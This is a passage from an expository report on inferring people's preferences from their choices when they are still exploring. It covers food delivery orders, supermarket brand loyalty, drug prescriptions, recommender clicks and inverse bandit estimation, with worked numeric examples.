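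An observer who treats the shares as strengths of liking can misjudge which of two people has the stronger preference. One diner likes the chicken slightly more than the curry and is certain of it, so she commits to chicken every night. Another knows from a friend that she would love one dish and detest the other, but has forgotten which, so she splits her order evenly between them. The observer will conclude that the first diner has a strong preference and the second has none. The Boltzmann formula can't correct this, because it converts repeated, independently noisy choices into values, and each diner has made a single decision.

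He should not treat doubt as a sign of error either. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of identifying choices that people could improve, including one based on how confident people are. In experiments on risky choice, the methods identified different choices.

### Tastes that people never discover

A commitment reveals what someone expects to like, and that expectation may be wrong. An experiment in *Preference discovery* shows how such mistakes can last. Its 646 participants spent a small budget in each of 10 or 20 rounds on invented fruits and on "bread", which always gave 65 points per unit. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points. The starting guesses could be off by up to 25 or 49 points, depending on the group, and buying one unit of a fruit showed its true value.

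Only 16 per cent of people with 10 rounds tried everything, compared with 50 per cent of those with 20. People with a larger budget were also more likely to try everything (36 per cent, compared with 27 per cent of those with a smaller budget). An observer would therefore make more mistakes about the tastes of people who had less time or money to experiment.

People's choices could settle before they had learned their tastes. In the 20-round group, 86 per cent tried nothing new in the last three rounds. Only half the group had tried every fruit by the end, so at least a third spent those three rounds repeating fruits they had already tried while others remained untried.

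Participants' remaining errors were mostly underestimates. A participant who overrated a fruit was likely to buy it and discover her mistake, but one who thought a fruit worth 78 points was worth only 45 had little reason to buy it instead of bread. By round 20, participants underrated the fruits they had never tried by 15 points on average. They still earned about 95 per cent of the points they could have earned in that round, but the loss could be larger with jobs or houses, which people cannot sample so easily.

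An observer would infer that participants disliked the 78-point fruit, whether he watched them never buy it or asked them to commit and saw them leave it off their lists. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, argue more generally that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at a person's true preferences. Consistent choices or a confident commitment therefore don't prove that someone knows what she likes.

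Neither doubt nor exploration explains some of the varied choices in the same experiment. In 21 per cent of choices, participants bought a good they had already tried when another available good, whose value they also knew, was worth more. Both values were on the screen, and participants gained nothing from mixing goods. In nearly two-thirds of these mistakes, the values differed by less than 10 points. This supports the view that some late variety is error, which may also have been true of the 2017 studies.

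### What the waiter can learn by asking

With a commitment question, the waiter can check whether the diner is ordering out of curiosity without comparing her first week with her last. The check takes a single evening, during which her knowledge stays the same.

Suppose that on her third evening she expects 70 points of enjoyment from the chicken and 68 from the curry, and adds an information bonus of 6 to the curry. Ignoring noise, she orders the curry, because its total is 74 and the chicken's is 70. If she has to choose all her remaining dinners now, the bonus disappears and she lists the chicken, so the waiter can conclude that she ordered the curry to learn about it. If she lists the curry every time, she either expects to enjoy it more or likes unfamiliar food for its own sake, and he cannot tell which. If she lists some of each, she may be unsure, or she may just not want the same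 dinner every night, a complication that doesn't arise when the rewards are points.

The list has to be final, or she will treat it as a plan she can revise after tasting the curry. But if the waiter holds her to it, she can't act on what she learns, and she could be stuck with a mistake for three weeks. He could instead offer to draw a card and hold her to the list only if it is an ace. Her list matters only if he draws the ace, and then she can't use anything she learns, so she still has no reason to list a dish just to try it. Most of the time he won't draw an ace, and she will remain free to explore.

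He should also ask how sure she is, because a diner who is certain about the chicken could write the same list as one who barely favours it. If she has never tried the soup and leaves it out, neither her list nor her confidence will show whether she would like it. He could bring her a free spoonful and then ask for the list again.

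## Food orders, supermarket baskets and recommendation feeds

A delivery company or a supermarket has a record of what each customer bought, but nobody controlled what she knew beforehand or how many more times she expected to choose, as an experimenter could. Most observers who infer tastes from choices work with records like these. Curiosity may influence these purchases, as it influences choices between slot machines, but it is harder to detect in them.

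### Restaurants that customers don't know

In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) looked for exploration in online food orders and concluded that customers actively try to reduce their uncertainty. Their preprint, *Exploration in the wild*, analyses 1,613,967 orders from 195,333 customers. It reports that customers directed their exploration by uncertainty, adjusted how much they explored to the average quality of restaurants in their city, and used a restaurant's features to guess whether it would be good.

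*Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* appears to describe the same orders, since the number of customers is identical. The orders were placed through the delivery company Deliveroo in February and March 2018 and involve 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities. That averages about 155 restaurants per city and eight orders per customer, so most customers could try only a small part of the available restaurants.

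An analyst looking for an information bonus in data like these needs to estimate how good a customer expects each restaurant to be and how unsure the customer is. The records include each restaurant's star rating, its price and the number of ratings it had when the customer ordered. If customers choose a poorly known restaurant more often than its apparent quality would predict, their choices match the upper confidence bound rule.

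But the number of ratings is a weak guide to a customer's uncertainty. Suppose people's opinions of a typical restaurant vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 stars. Five ratings give the average opinion to within about 0.36 stars, and 500 ratings give it to within 0.04. But the customer wants to know whether she will enjoy the food herself, and her opinion could differ from the average as much as anyone else's. Her total uncertainty is about 0.88 stars after five ratings and 0.80 after 500. If customers strongly favoured restaurants with few ratings, an analyst should suspect a cause in addition to exploration, such as discounts at newly opened places.

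Measuring uncertainty by how much a restaurant's ratings disagree creates a different problem, because tastes that the analyst cannot see may produce an apparent bonus. For example, four restaurants might all average 4 stars. Every customer gives the first one 4. Half of the customers give each of the other three 5 stars and half give it 3, and whether a customer likes one of them is independent of whether they like another. If customers know their own tastes perfectly and order from whichever restaurant they like best, nobody is exploring. Only one customer in eight dislikes all three divisive restaurants and orders from the first. The other three split the remaining orders equally, so each gets 29 per cent, more than twice as many as the first restaurant despite having the same average rating.

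Repeat orders could help separate the two explanations. A customer who chose a divisive restaurant because she already loved it should keep ordering from it, while one who chose it to learn about it should return only if she liked the food. But a two-month record doesn't show whether a customer's first recorded order was her first. An analyst would have to focus on customers who had just joined, and even they might already have eaten at the restaurant in person.

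The finding about cities is similarly ambiguous. Where restaurants are better on average, an untried one is more likely to be good, so a customer who explores sensibly should try more of them. A customer with no exploration bonus might do the same, because she would also expect more from untried restaurants.

A customer who generalises from features such as cuisine can learn about a restaurant without ordering from it. Suppose her uncertainty about each of two Thai restaurants is 10 points, her enjoyment of one has a correlation of 0.6 with her enjoyment of the other, and individual meals vary by 4 points. One meal at the first restaurant lowers her uncertainty about the second from 10 points to 8.3. An observer who counts only her orders from each restaurant will underestimate how much she knows about the second and how much she can learn from one meal, since each meal also teaches her about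 Thai restaurants in general.

*Recommender for Its Purpose* (2024), an analysis of food delivery data from three cities in different countries, found that repeat orders were ubiquitous and that a customer's situation influenced repeat and exploratory orders differently. Its simple recommenders, designed separately for each kind of order, outperformed general-purpose models. This is a good reason for a delivery company to treat the two kinds separately, but it doesn't show that customers place exploratory orders to learn. Someone at a friend's flat may try a new restaurant only because her usual one doesn't deliver there.

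The food orders therefore match the laboratory evidence and show that the pattern isn't confined to students playing for points. But they are weaker evidence of its cause, because customers' unobserved tastes can influence which restaurants become well known, how much their ratings vary and who orders from them. In the Horizon Task, the experimenter decides which machine is lesser-known, so unobserved tastes cannot explain why participants choose it.

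### Shoppers who stay with a brand

Supermarket customers, by contrast, became less likely to try an alternative the longer they had been buying the same product. Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and their colleagues found this in a study of more than 280,000 customers over several years.

In the supermarket data, shoppers became less likely to explore the longer they kept buying the same product, which an information bonus doesn't predict. While a shopper keeps buying the same coffee, she learns nothing about the others. Her uncertainty about them stays the same if they never change, and grows if their recipes and prices change, as it does for neglected slot machines whose payoffs drift. All else equal, curiosity should then make her more likely to try another coffee as the streak goes on.

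Riefer and colleagues explain this by coherency, meaning that people adjust their preferences to fit their past choices. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* models this idea by placing products and preferences in the same attribute space. Each choice moves a person's preference towards the chosen product and away from the rejected ones, which makes her more likely to repeat the choice.

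A simplified example with one attribute shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a shopper's ideal coffee has a strength of 5, and the two brands on the shelf have strengths of 4 and 6. She likes them equally and picks the stronger one by chance. If each purchase moves her ideal a tenth of the way towards the coffee she bought, it reaches 5.1 after one purchase of the stronger brand and about 5.65 after ten. The stronger brand is then 0.35 away from her ideal and the weaker one 1.65 away. She now clearly prefers the stronger brand, and that preference comes entirely from having bought it.

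An observer who infers after ten purchases that a shopper likes the stronger brand is right about her current taste, but would be wrong to conclude that she has always had it or would have it if her first choice had been different. A coupon for the weaker brand on her first visit might have produced the opposite preference. With an information bonus, the observer's error shrinks as the shopper learns about the options. With coherency, her taste changes as she chooses, so the observer can't infer her original taste from further purchases.

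The supermarket pattern could also come from fixed differences between shoppers. Suppose half of the shoppers try another brand on 40 per cent of their trips and the other half on 10 per cent, and these rates never change. At first, the average rate is 25 per cent. After five repeat purchases, most of the shoppers with the higher rate have switched and dropped out of the comparison, so the average among those still on a streak is 13 per cent. The average falls as streaks get longer, even though no shopper has become less inclined to explore.

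Riefer and colleagues found stable differences between shoppers. According to the university's account in Neuroscience News, each person's rate of exploring held steady over many years across six very different products, and the trends in exploration appeared alongside these stable rates. Differences between people are therefore less likely to fully explain the trends. But the same sorting can happen among the brands that one person buys. If she leaves mediocre coffees on 40 per cent of trips and good ones on 10 per cent, her long streaks will mostly be with good coffees, and her exploration will seem to decline even though her liking for each coffee never changes.

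Love explained in Research Live's *When people are willing to try new products* that customers on a long streak of buying the same product redeemed coupons for it faster and coupons for new products more slowly. Shoppers who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use a coupon to try something new. This is further evidence against an information bonus that grows as a shopper neglects the alternatives. But shoppers who already liked their current brand more would respond the same way, so the coupon results don't show whether buying a product made people like it.

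Experiments are better suited to that question. In the first experiment of *How decisions and the desire for coherency*, people's preferences shifted towards attributes that had favoured their earlier choice and away from those of the rejected options, as the model predicts. This makes it plausible that liking changes in supermarkets too, but it doesn't show how much of a long streak the change explains.

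The food and supermarket results are compatible, because a person may try new restaurants to learn about them and still settle into a routine with detergents she has bought for years. An observer who corrected both kinds of choice for curiosity would probably overcorrect her detergent purchases.

### Separating taste from experiment in drug prescriptions

Economists have long had to separate taste from learning in purchase records. They build a complete model of a consumer who has fixed tastes, learns about products by using them and plans ahead. They then estimate the tastes, beliefs and attitudes to risk that best explain her sequence of purchases. Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, applied this approach to prescriptions for stomach ulcers and related conditions.

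They credit Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane's earlier work on brand choice for the observation that uncertainty draws consumers who plan ahead towards unfamiliar products and puts off those who dislike risk. A record of repeated purchases could therefore come from a consumer with no curiosity, or from a curious one whose dislike of risk is stronger.

Crawford and Shum had records of 34,972 patients in the Rome area who received 98,634 prescriptions between mid-1990 and the end of 1992. They left out patients who appeared in the first months of the data, since those patients might have begun treatment earlier. They treated four leading drugs as separate options and combined 19 others into a fifth. The market leader, ranitidine, accounted for 64 per cent of prescriptions.

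In the model, a patient who takes a drug gets some amount of symptom relief, x, which varies around an average that is particular to her and that drug. Her utility from the prescription is

u = −exp(−r · x) − α · p + ε

where r measures her dislike of risk, p is the price, α is how much she minds paying it, and ε covers passing influences that the researchers can't see. The exponential makes poor relief hurt her more than equally large good relief helps her.

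Before trying a drug, she and her doctor believe that her average relief will be m, with variance V. Individual experiences vary around her average with variance s². After each prescription, they update m and V using the Kalman filter for fixed payoffs, so m moves towards the relief she felt and V shrinks.

The expected utility of the next prescription, apart from price and passing influences, is

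−exp(−r · [m − ½ · r · (s² + V)])

The bracket shows the penalty for uncertainty. For a patient who dislikes risk, an unfamiliar drug loses ½ · r · V points of expected relief compared with one she knows perfectly. With the estimated r of 0.99, the initial variance of 2.48 gives a penalty of 1.23 points. One prescription of ranitidine reduces the variance to 0.70 and the penalty to 0.35. This reduction of 0.88 points is larger than the 0.59-point gap in average relief between the best and worst drugs for the most common type of patient.

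Experimentation enters through the future. The doctor chooses the drug with the highest value of

W = expected utility now + δ · E[(1 − h) · W next]

where h is the chance that the patient recovers after this prescription and needs no more drugs, and δ is how much the next prescription counts relative to this one. A drug that teaches the patient something useful raises the second term, so her information bonus follows from the model instead of being a separate number to estimate. A patient who will probably recover soon has little use for information. The most common type begins with a 43 per cent chance of recovering after one prescription, while the sickest type begins with a 13 per cent chance and so has a longer horizon. (The full model also includes learning about how well each drug cures her.)

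Crawford and Shum assume a distribution for ε that makes the probability of choosing each drug proportional to exp(W). This is the Boltzmann model, but W includes beliefs, risk and the value of learning, whereas a simpler observer would include only liking.

### What identifies the tastes

Different parts of the prescription record inform different parts of the model. First prescriptions mostly reflect what doctors believe before seeing how a patient responds. Later ones reflect the patient's own experience with the drugs, so the change between early and late choices indicates how much patients differ. How readily patients switch drugs indicates how much they dislike risk, and how switching changes as a patient takes a drug more times indicates how much she learns from one prescription.

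The separation also requires Crawford and Shum to assume that doctors choose only in their patients' interests, and that prior beliefs are correct on average for every drug except omeprazole, which had just entered the market. With correct beliefs, a patient's first experience of a drug is as likely to be a good surprise as a bad one. Without risk aversion, patients should therefore be no more likely on average to take a drug again than they were to take it the first time. In the data they were much more likely to take it again, and in the model, risk aversion accounts for the difference.

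Coherency could also explain this persistence, because if taking a drug makes a patient like it more, she will be more likely to repeat it than she was to start it. The model assumes that her average relief from each drug never changes, so any such effect would count as risk aversion. Repeated prescriptions could also reflect something the doctor noticed at the first visit. Crawford and Shum allow for this with four types of patient that the doctor can recognise and the researchers can't, but a diagnosis may contain more detail than four types can capture.

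Crawford and Shum also assumed how much doctors plan ahead. They fixed δ at 0.95 instead of estimating it, so their model does not test whether doctors experiment on purpose. In the raw data, among patients with eight prescriptions, 10.0 per cent switched drugs at the second, 8.8 per cent at the third and 3.1 per cent at the fourth, and then switching became more common again. Early switches are consistent with experimentation and late ones with acting on what the patient has learned, but Crawford and Shum call this pattern only suggestive.

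The estimates imply that a single prescription removes over two-thirds of a patient's initial uncertainty. Crawford and Shum simulated 5,000 patients under different conditions to see how uncertainty affected choices.

| Simulated condition | Average utility | Ranitidine's share | Share of the 19 smaller drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients learn by taking drugs | −28.7 | 60.4% | 19.3% |
| Patients know from the start how well each drug suits them | −26.4 | 22.4% | 41.8% |
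| Doctors cannot tell types of patient apart | −31.9 | 41.6% | 35.4% |

Forcing patients to stay on their first drug lowered average utility to −30.6. Trying other drugs therefore helped them, but less than the doctor's initial diagnosis did.

In the model, ranitidine's market share falls by nearly two-thirds when patients know how well each drug suits them, although their tastes are the same. Someone who inferred preferences from the actual prescriptions would therefore greatly overestimate how many patients ranitidine suits best. This error would favour the familiar drug, whereas an observer who overlooks an information bonus overestimates how much people like unfamiliar options.

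The size of the fall is less certain, because a few very long treatments made the average treatment much longer in the simulation with full information. The smaller drugs relieve symptoms in some patients but do little to cure them, so patients who prefer these drugs may stay ill longer and collect more prescriptions. That would raise the smaller drugs' share of prescriptions more than their share of patients.

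The model also fails to reproduce much of the early change in prescribing. In the real data, the smaller drugs' share fell from 22.7 per cent of first prescriptions to 15.1 per cent of second ones. In data simulated from the fitted model, it fell only from 21.0 to 20.3 per cent. The model matched overall shares better. Because early choices matter most for separating taste from experiment, the poor fit at the second prescription makes the model's estimate of each less convincing.

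### Clicks that teach the recommender

On a music or video service, the observer also chooses what the user sees next. A user who knows this has another reason to click on something or avoid it, because her click may change her later recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether users adapt their behaviour to a recommendation algorithm to get better recommendations later, which they call strategization.

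The researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. They told about half of them that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the rest that the study's purpose was to learn what people in general like. Everyone then had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, some participants heard that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some heard that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and some heard nothing about the weighting.

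The player in fact chose every song at random, so participants' clicks could not affect its recommendations. Any differences in behaviour between the groups therefore had to come from what the researchers had told them.

Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes per session than the others. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds (p = 0.009) and listened to each song for roughly 18 per cent less time. Those who thought the algorithm tracked likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time.

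The groups differed in what they thought a like would do. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had stronger opinions about music than the other, but an observer who took a like as a direct sign of enjoyment would conclude that it did.

The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues attribute it to planning ahead, but a promise of personal recommendations might also make people pay more attention. More attentive participants might rate more songs, skip more and use more of the controls, even if they weren't trying to teach the algorithm. If they were trying to teach it, those who believed that it tracked listening time should have varied their listening time more when they expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this interaction, which they call surprising, and suggest that participants assumed from experience that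 recommenders give the most weight to likes.

Like the Horizon Task, the experiment gave one group a chance to benefit later from their present behaviour. But participants in the Horizon Task gather information for themselves, while here they supply it to the recommender. The experiment shows that clicks depend on more than liking, but Cen and colleagues did not measure whether people clicked on unfamiliar music to find out whether they liked it. Someone who skipped a song quickly could have been sampling more songs or registering a dislike, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

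In the survey afterwards, some participants described avoiding songs they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones, and others gave a thumbs-up to songs they disliked in order to hear more from the same genre. One participant deliberately kept exploratory clicks out of the record by using private browsing "to just check something but not mess up my preferences". About 47 per cent of participants described behaving strategically on their own platforms. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

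To include this motive in the earlier choice formula, let t(a) be how much the chooser expects to gain or lose from what option a teaches the recommender:

P(a) ∝ exp(β* · [Q(a) + b(a) + t(a)])

Suppose a listener expects to enjoy a harp recording 5 points less than her usual music, but her curiosity adds a bonus of 8. If her choice doesn't affect her recommendations, the harp recording comes out 3 points ahead. If she expects one click to fill her feed with harp music, and would give up 6 points to avoid that, it falls 3 points behind. Ignoring noise, she then plays her usual music, and the service records no interest in harps. In a private window she plays the harp recording, but the service doesn't record that interest either.

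Correcting for curiosity alone would make the observer's estimate worse. The harp is truly 5 points behind, and an observer who knew the noise scale would infer from her choices that it was 3 points behind. If he then subtracted the 8-point curiosity bonus, he would put it 11 points behind, because her fear of a feed full of harps had already cancelled most of that bonus.

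## Inferring rewards by watching someone learn

Although exploration misleads observers who ignore it, modelling it can help them infer preferences. A waiter who knows that the diner is still learning the menu can use changes in her orders to infer how much she liked each dish. If she tries the soup twice but keeps going back to the curry for two weeks before settling on the chicken, the soup was probably much worse than the chicken and the curry only slightly worse. If she already knew the menu and ordered chicken every night, the waiter could tell that she likes the other dishes less, but not how much less.

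Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, formalized this idea as the inverse bandit problem, which is to estimate the arms' average rewards from a learner's choices without seeing the rewards she received. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) had already defined such a problem, and noted that a learner's choices are not repeated draws from one distribution, because she chooses differently as she finds out what she likes. Most methods for inferring rewards ignore this change. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, even research that tries to model people more realistically usually assumes that their way of choosing stays fixed.

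The observer can recover only the differences between payoffs, because a typical learner would make the same choices if every option paid 10 points more. Guo and colleagues therefore give their observer the payoff of the best option, without identifying that option, and have it estimate how much less the others pay.

### What the moment of giving up reveals

One of the learners they analyse tries all the options in turn and drops an option for good once it is clearly worse than the best. "Clearly" has an exact meaning here. If the learner plans to make T choices and has tried each remaining option n times, she drops an option when its observed average trails the best by at least

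2 · √(2 · ln T / n)

This margin shrinks as n grows, because averages become more reliable. She drops an option in the first round that its shortfall exceeds the margin, so the shortfall is then approximately equal to the margin, which the observer can calculate without seeing any payoffs.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner plans 10,000 choices. If she drops an option after 300 tries, the observer infers that it is about 0.50 worse than the best. Quadrupling the number of tries halves the inferred gap, so if she drops the option after 1,200 tries, he infers a gap of about 0.25.

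The same reasoning works for a learner who follows the upper confidence bound rule. Take the earlier diner who rated chicken at 70 with an uncertainty of 2 and curry at 68 with an uncertainty of 6, so that with θ = 1 the curry had the higher score. Suppose she keeps rating it at 68 as she gets to know it. She goes back to chicken when her uncertainty about the curry falls to about 4, because the two scores are then equal:

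Q(chicken) − Q(curry) ≈ θ · [σ(curry) − σ(chicken)] = 4 − 2 = 2

A waiter who knows θ and both uncertainties can therefore work out that she rates the chicken 2 points higher. The waiter measures her preference against the information bonus, which would have made a Boltzmann observer think she preferred the curry.

The method depends on a learner whose timing responds to what she tastes. Guo and colleagues give a counterexample, a learner who picks at random for a set number of rounds and then commits to whatever has done best. A diner might order at random for nine nights and then order her favourite for the other nineteen. Her first nine orders would have been the same however the food tasted, so they reveal nothing about her preferences. When she commits, the waiter learns which dish she rates highest, but not by how much. Similarly, an observer who cannot see the payoffs learns nothing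 from the instructed plays in the Horizon Task, although the participant learns about the machines from them.

Counting how often the learner chose each option is not enough either. For efficient learners, the count is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the option's shortfall, but the constant of proportionality varies between options. Guo and colleagues show that calculating the shortfall from the count therefore leaves an error that does not disappear however long the record is. The observer needs to know when the learner made each choice.

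### How accurate the observer can be

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every learner and every method of inference. If the learner tries an inferior option n times on average, the observer's expected error about that option is at least

(1/16) · min(1/√E[n], 1)

where E[n] is the average of n over many repetitions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns options that either pay or don't, with chances of paying between a quarter and three quarters. Strictly, it considers two sets of payoffs that are hard to tell apart, and shows that the error must be at least this large for one of them.

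Suppose two restaurants are identical except that one makes slightly better curry. After n plates of curry, the diner's estimate of its average quality still has an uncertainty proportional to 1/√n. If the difference between the curries is smaller than this uncertainty, she cannot tell which restaurant she is in. Her orders depend on the curry only through what she tasted, so the waiter cannot tell from them either.

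On a 100-point scale, the limit is about 3 points for an option the learner tries 4 times and 0.6 points for one she tries 100 times. These figures are optimistic because the factor of 1/16 makes the limit loose. The rate at which the limit shrinks matters more than the exact figures, since halving it takes four times as many tries.

For both of the learners described above, the estimators come close to this limit. Their error is at most a constant times

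√(ln(E[n] · √K) / E[n])

where K is the number of options. Apart from the logarithm and the constant, an observer who had seen every payoff and averaged them would do no better. This is the most surprising result in the paper, because he has seen none of them.

The observer can infer the rewards more accurately when the learner loses more reward while learning. With two options, her regret is the difference between their average rewards multiplied by the number of times she tries the worse one, so lower regret means fewer choices that reveal how much worse it is. In simulations with two options, the observer's mean squared error was close to inversely proportional to the learner's regret. With four options, the worst ones were the hardest to estimate because the learner abandoned them soonest.

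Very efficient learners try a bad option only about ln T times in T choices. Increasing T from a thousand to a million only doubles ln T, which reduces the lowest possible error in estimating the rewards by less than a third. Guo and colleagues consider learners that explore more than necessary, for whom the error falls faster.

Their accuracy guarantee also applies only to long records. For two options and an efficient learner, T must be at least 64 · ln T divided by the square of the shortfall. That is about 1,900 choices if one option is worse by half the payoff range, and about 9,400 if it is worse by a quarter.

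The method suits the reanalysis of old experiments. Guo and colleagues simulated a search for the battery-charging protocol that gives the longest battery life, using lifetimes based on real data and physical models. They used the order in which the search tried the protocols to estimate the lifetimes of those it had rejected, and the estimates improved as the search went on. Here the observer knows the learner's rule because engineers wrote it.

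### Recovering beliefs instead of payoffs

If the diner had a bad plate of curry and never ordered it again, her orders cannot show that the curry is usually good. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to infer what the learner believes at each point. In this report's terms, they infer the differences between her value estimates, which may be wrong. They argue that without further information, an observer can learn nothing else about reward from the choices of someone who is still learning.

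Their learners choose at random, with probabilities that depend on value estimates and uncertainties. The model approximates Thompson sampling. In one version, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = Φ((Q(a) − κ) / σ(a))

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To run this backwards, the observer finds the point z(a) at which the curve reaches P(a). The difference between two value estimates is then

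Q(A) − Q(B) = z(A) · σ(A) − z(B) · σ(B)

and κ cancels out.

Suppose the diner orders chicken with a probability of 84 per cent and curry with a probability of 16 per cent, and her uncertainties are 2 points for the chicken and 5 for the curry. The curve reaches 84 per cent at +1 and 16 per cent at −1, so the difference is

1 · 2 − (−1) · 5 = 7

She rates the chicken 7 points higher than the curry. An observer who assumed that she knew both dishes equally well, with an uncertainty of 2 for each, would estimate the gap at 2 + 2 = 4 points. He would conclude from her occasional curry orders that her ratings of the two dishes are close, but she orders the curry mostly because she is unsure how good it is.

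The inference also depends on the exact choice rule. For a diner who actually uses Thompson sampling, the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²), so choosing chicken 84 per cent of the time would mean a difference of 5.4 points instead of 7. Petriconi and colleagues prove that the error stays small if the true rule is close enough to the assumed one.

The observer can calculate the learner's uncertainties without seeing any payoffs. If she uses the Kalman filter, they depend only on how unsure she was at the start, how variable the payoffs are and how often she has tried each option. The observer must know the first two. In simulations, Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer a starting variance for one option that ranged from a quarter of the true value to four times that value. The errors were largest early on and generally faded as the learner gained experience.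 In their set-up, where the starting variance and the noise variance are both 1, an observer who assumes a starting variance of 4 overestimates the learner's uncertainty by 26 per cent after one try and by 4 per cent after ten.

The error from misjudging how variable the payoffs are would not shrink with more tries. After many tries, the learner's uncertainty is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so an observer who assumes twice the true standard deviation will keep inferring reward differences twice as large as the real ones.

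### When choice becomes nearly certain

The inversion fails when the learner almost always makes the same choice. With the diner's uncertainties of 2 and 5, raising the share of chicken from 84 to 85 per cent increases the inferred difference by about 0.3 points. Raising it from 98 to 99 per cent adds 1.9 points, and from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 5.3. If she orders chicken every night, the formula gives an infinite difference.

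The cause is that the curve is flat at its ends. Once she is nearly sure that the chicken is better, her choices would be almost the same whether she rated it 16 points higher or 22. A hundred orders would not be enough to tell the two cases apart reliably, because a diner who picks chicken with 99 per cent probability has a 37 per cent chance of ordering it all hundred times.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner picks something other than her most frequent choice, and in which both that option and her usual one have at least some minimum probability. A higher minimum makes each estimate more stable but leaves fewer rounds, and qualifying rounds become scarce as she settles on a favourite. Their main measure of error averages over the whole record and counts excluded rounds as zero, so it can be small merely because few rounds qualify. They warn about this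 in the simulations with eight options.

Even for usable rounds, the observer has to know the learner's choice probabilities, which can't be read from a single choice. Petriconi and colleagues solve this in one set of simulations by having the learner make 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices before updating her beliefs, so that the observer can count frequencies while nothing changes. They also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who updates continually, but they offer no guarantee for that method. If the waiter estimates 84 per cent from 28 dinners, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Within one standard error either way, the inferred difference ranges from about 5 to 9 points, even if the diner learned nothing all month.

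### Getting the learner wrong

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses simulated learners in problems that involve sequences of moves to study how much an observer loses by ignoring learning or modelling it badly. The observer sees what happens to the learner but not how much she enjoys it. For each taste she might have, he works out how much she would have enjoyed what happened and how that would have changed her estimates, then checks how well the updated estimates predict what she does next.

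In the simplest example, a machine has two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but the machine sometimes swaps the fruit. If it swaps half the time, the buttons make no difference. Someone who knows this presses at random, so an observer can't infer her taste from her choices. Someone still learning, who presses one button and gets an apple, will lean towards that button next time if she prefers apples and towards the other if she prefers bananas. An observer can therefore learn about her taste from her next choice, even though she is wrong about the machine.

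Experts were sometimes more informative than learners, for example when the machine rarely swapped the fruit. In a larger test on a five-by-five grid, experts revealed more than learners when choices were precise but less when choices were noisy. In small randomly generated problems, learners revealed more overall, although the observer learned less from each attempt. Giles and Chan explain that the expert's choices keep giving evidence about one informative question, while the learner's choices give evidence about many different ones as her experience changes.

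The grid had one hole and two squares with rewards, each worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. That makes 25 possible combinations, so the observer started by giving the true one a probability of 4 per cent. After watching 181 attempts and treating the learner as someone who already knew the grid, the observer gave the true combination a probability barely above 4 per cent. Inference was worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner came to behave like an expert. It was about as poor when the observer treated an expert as a learner.

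An observer who knew that she was learning, but was wrong about how, did much better than one who ignored learning. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets whether the learner judges a move by her current estimate of what will follow it or by everything that actually followed. When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true combination a probability of at least 20 per cent. His advantage disappeared only when the assumed value was very far from the true one.

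A probability of 20 per cent is five times what the observer started with, but he is still more likely than not to be wrong. The test also made his task easier, because he knew the learner's noise level and starting estimates, and she had no information bonus. It therefore does not show what happens when he overlooks her curiosity or misjudges her starting estimates.

### People as learners

An observer can't look up the rule a diner follows the way an engineer can look up a computer program's. Guo and colleagues show that an observer who knows the form of the rule but not its constants can still recover the shortfalls up to a common factor. For example, he could tell that the soup is twice as far behind the chicken as the curry is, but not whether one diner cares more about the difference than another does, because each diner may have her own factor.

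An observer who doesn't know the form of the learner's rule can't reliably infer even the ratios. A diner who uses Feynman's threshold abandons every disappointing dish after one plate, so her timing doesn't show which dishes were dreadful and which were only dull. A waiter who assumed she was using the elimination rule would infer that all the rejected dishes were equally bad. Her timing is more informative about the dish she settles on, which must have beaten the threshold that night.

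That rule is in any case far too cautious for a restaurant. With two dishes and 28 dinners, she could have at most 14 plates of each, and the margin would still be

2 · √(2 · ln 28 / 14) = 1.38

This is more than the range from 0 to 1, so she could never drop either dish, even if one were perfect and the other inedible, whereas real diners give up on bad food sooner.

People also vary their choices for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Suppose the diner gives up the curry in her first week because it is much worse than the chicken, then orders it once more on her last night because the kitchen has run out of chicken. A waiter who takes her last curry as the moment she gave it up will think she needed four weeks to decide and conclude that the dishes were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues mention that people are known to choose at random, but leave such learners as an open problem.

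The method of Petriconi and colleagues allows for randomness but requires the observer to know the learner's uncertainties. These are hard to estimate for people, who may hold false beliefs about the task. Paunov and colleagues' participants, for example, seemed to misjudge how often payoffs jumped. Outside the laboratory, people also learn from sources that the observer's record doesn't include. The diner may have read reviews or tasted a friend's curry, and so know a dish well after ordering it once. The model can account for what she learns about one option from another, but only if the observer already knows how she relates them.

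### The nearest thing to a human test

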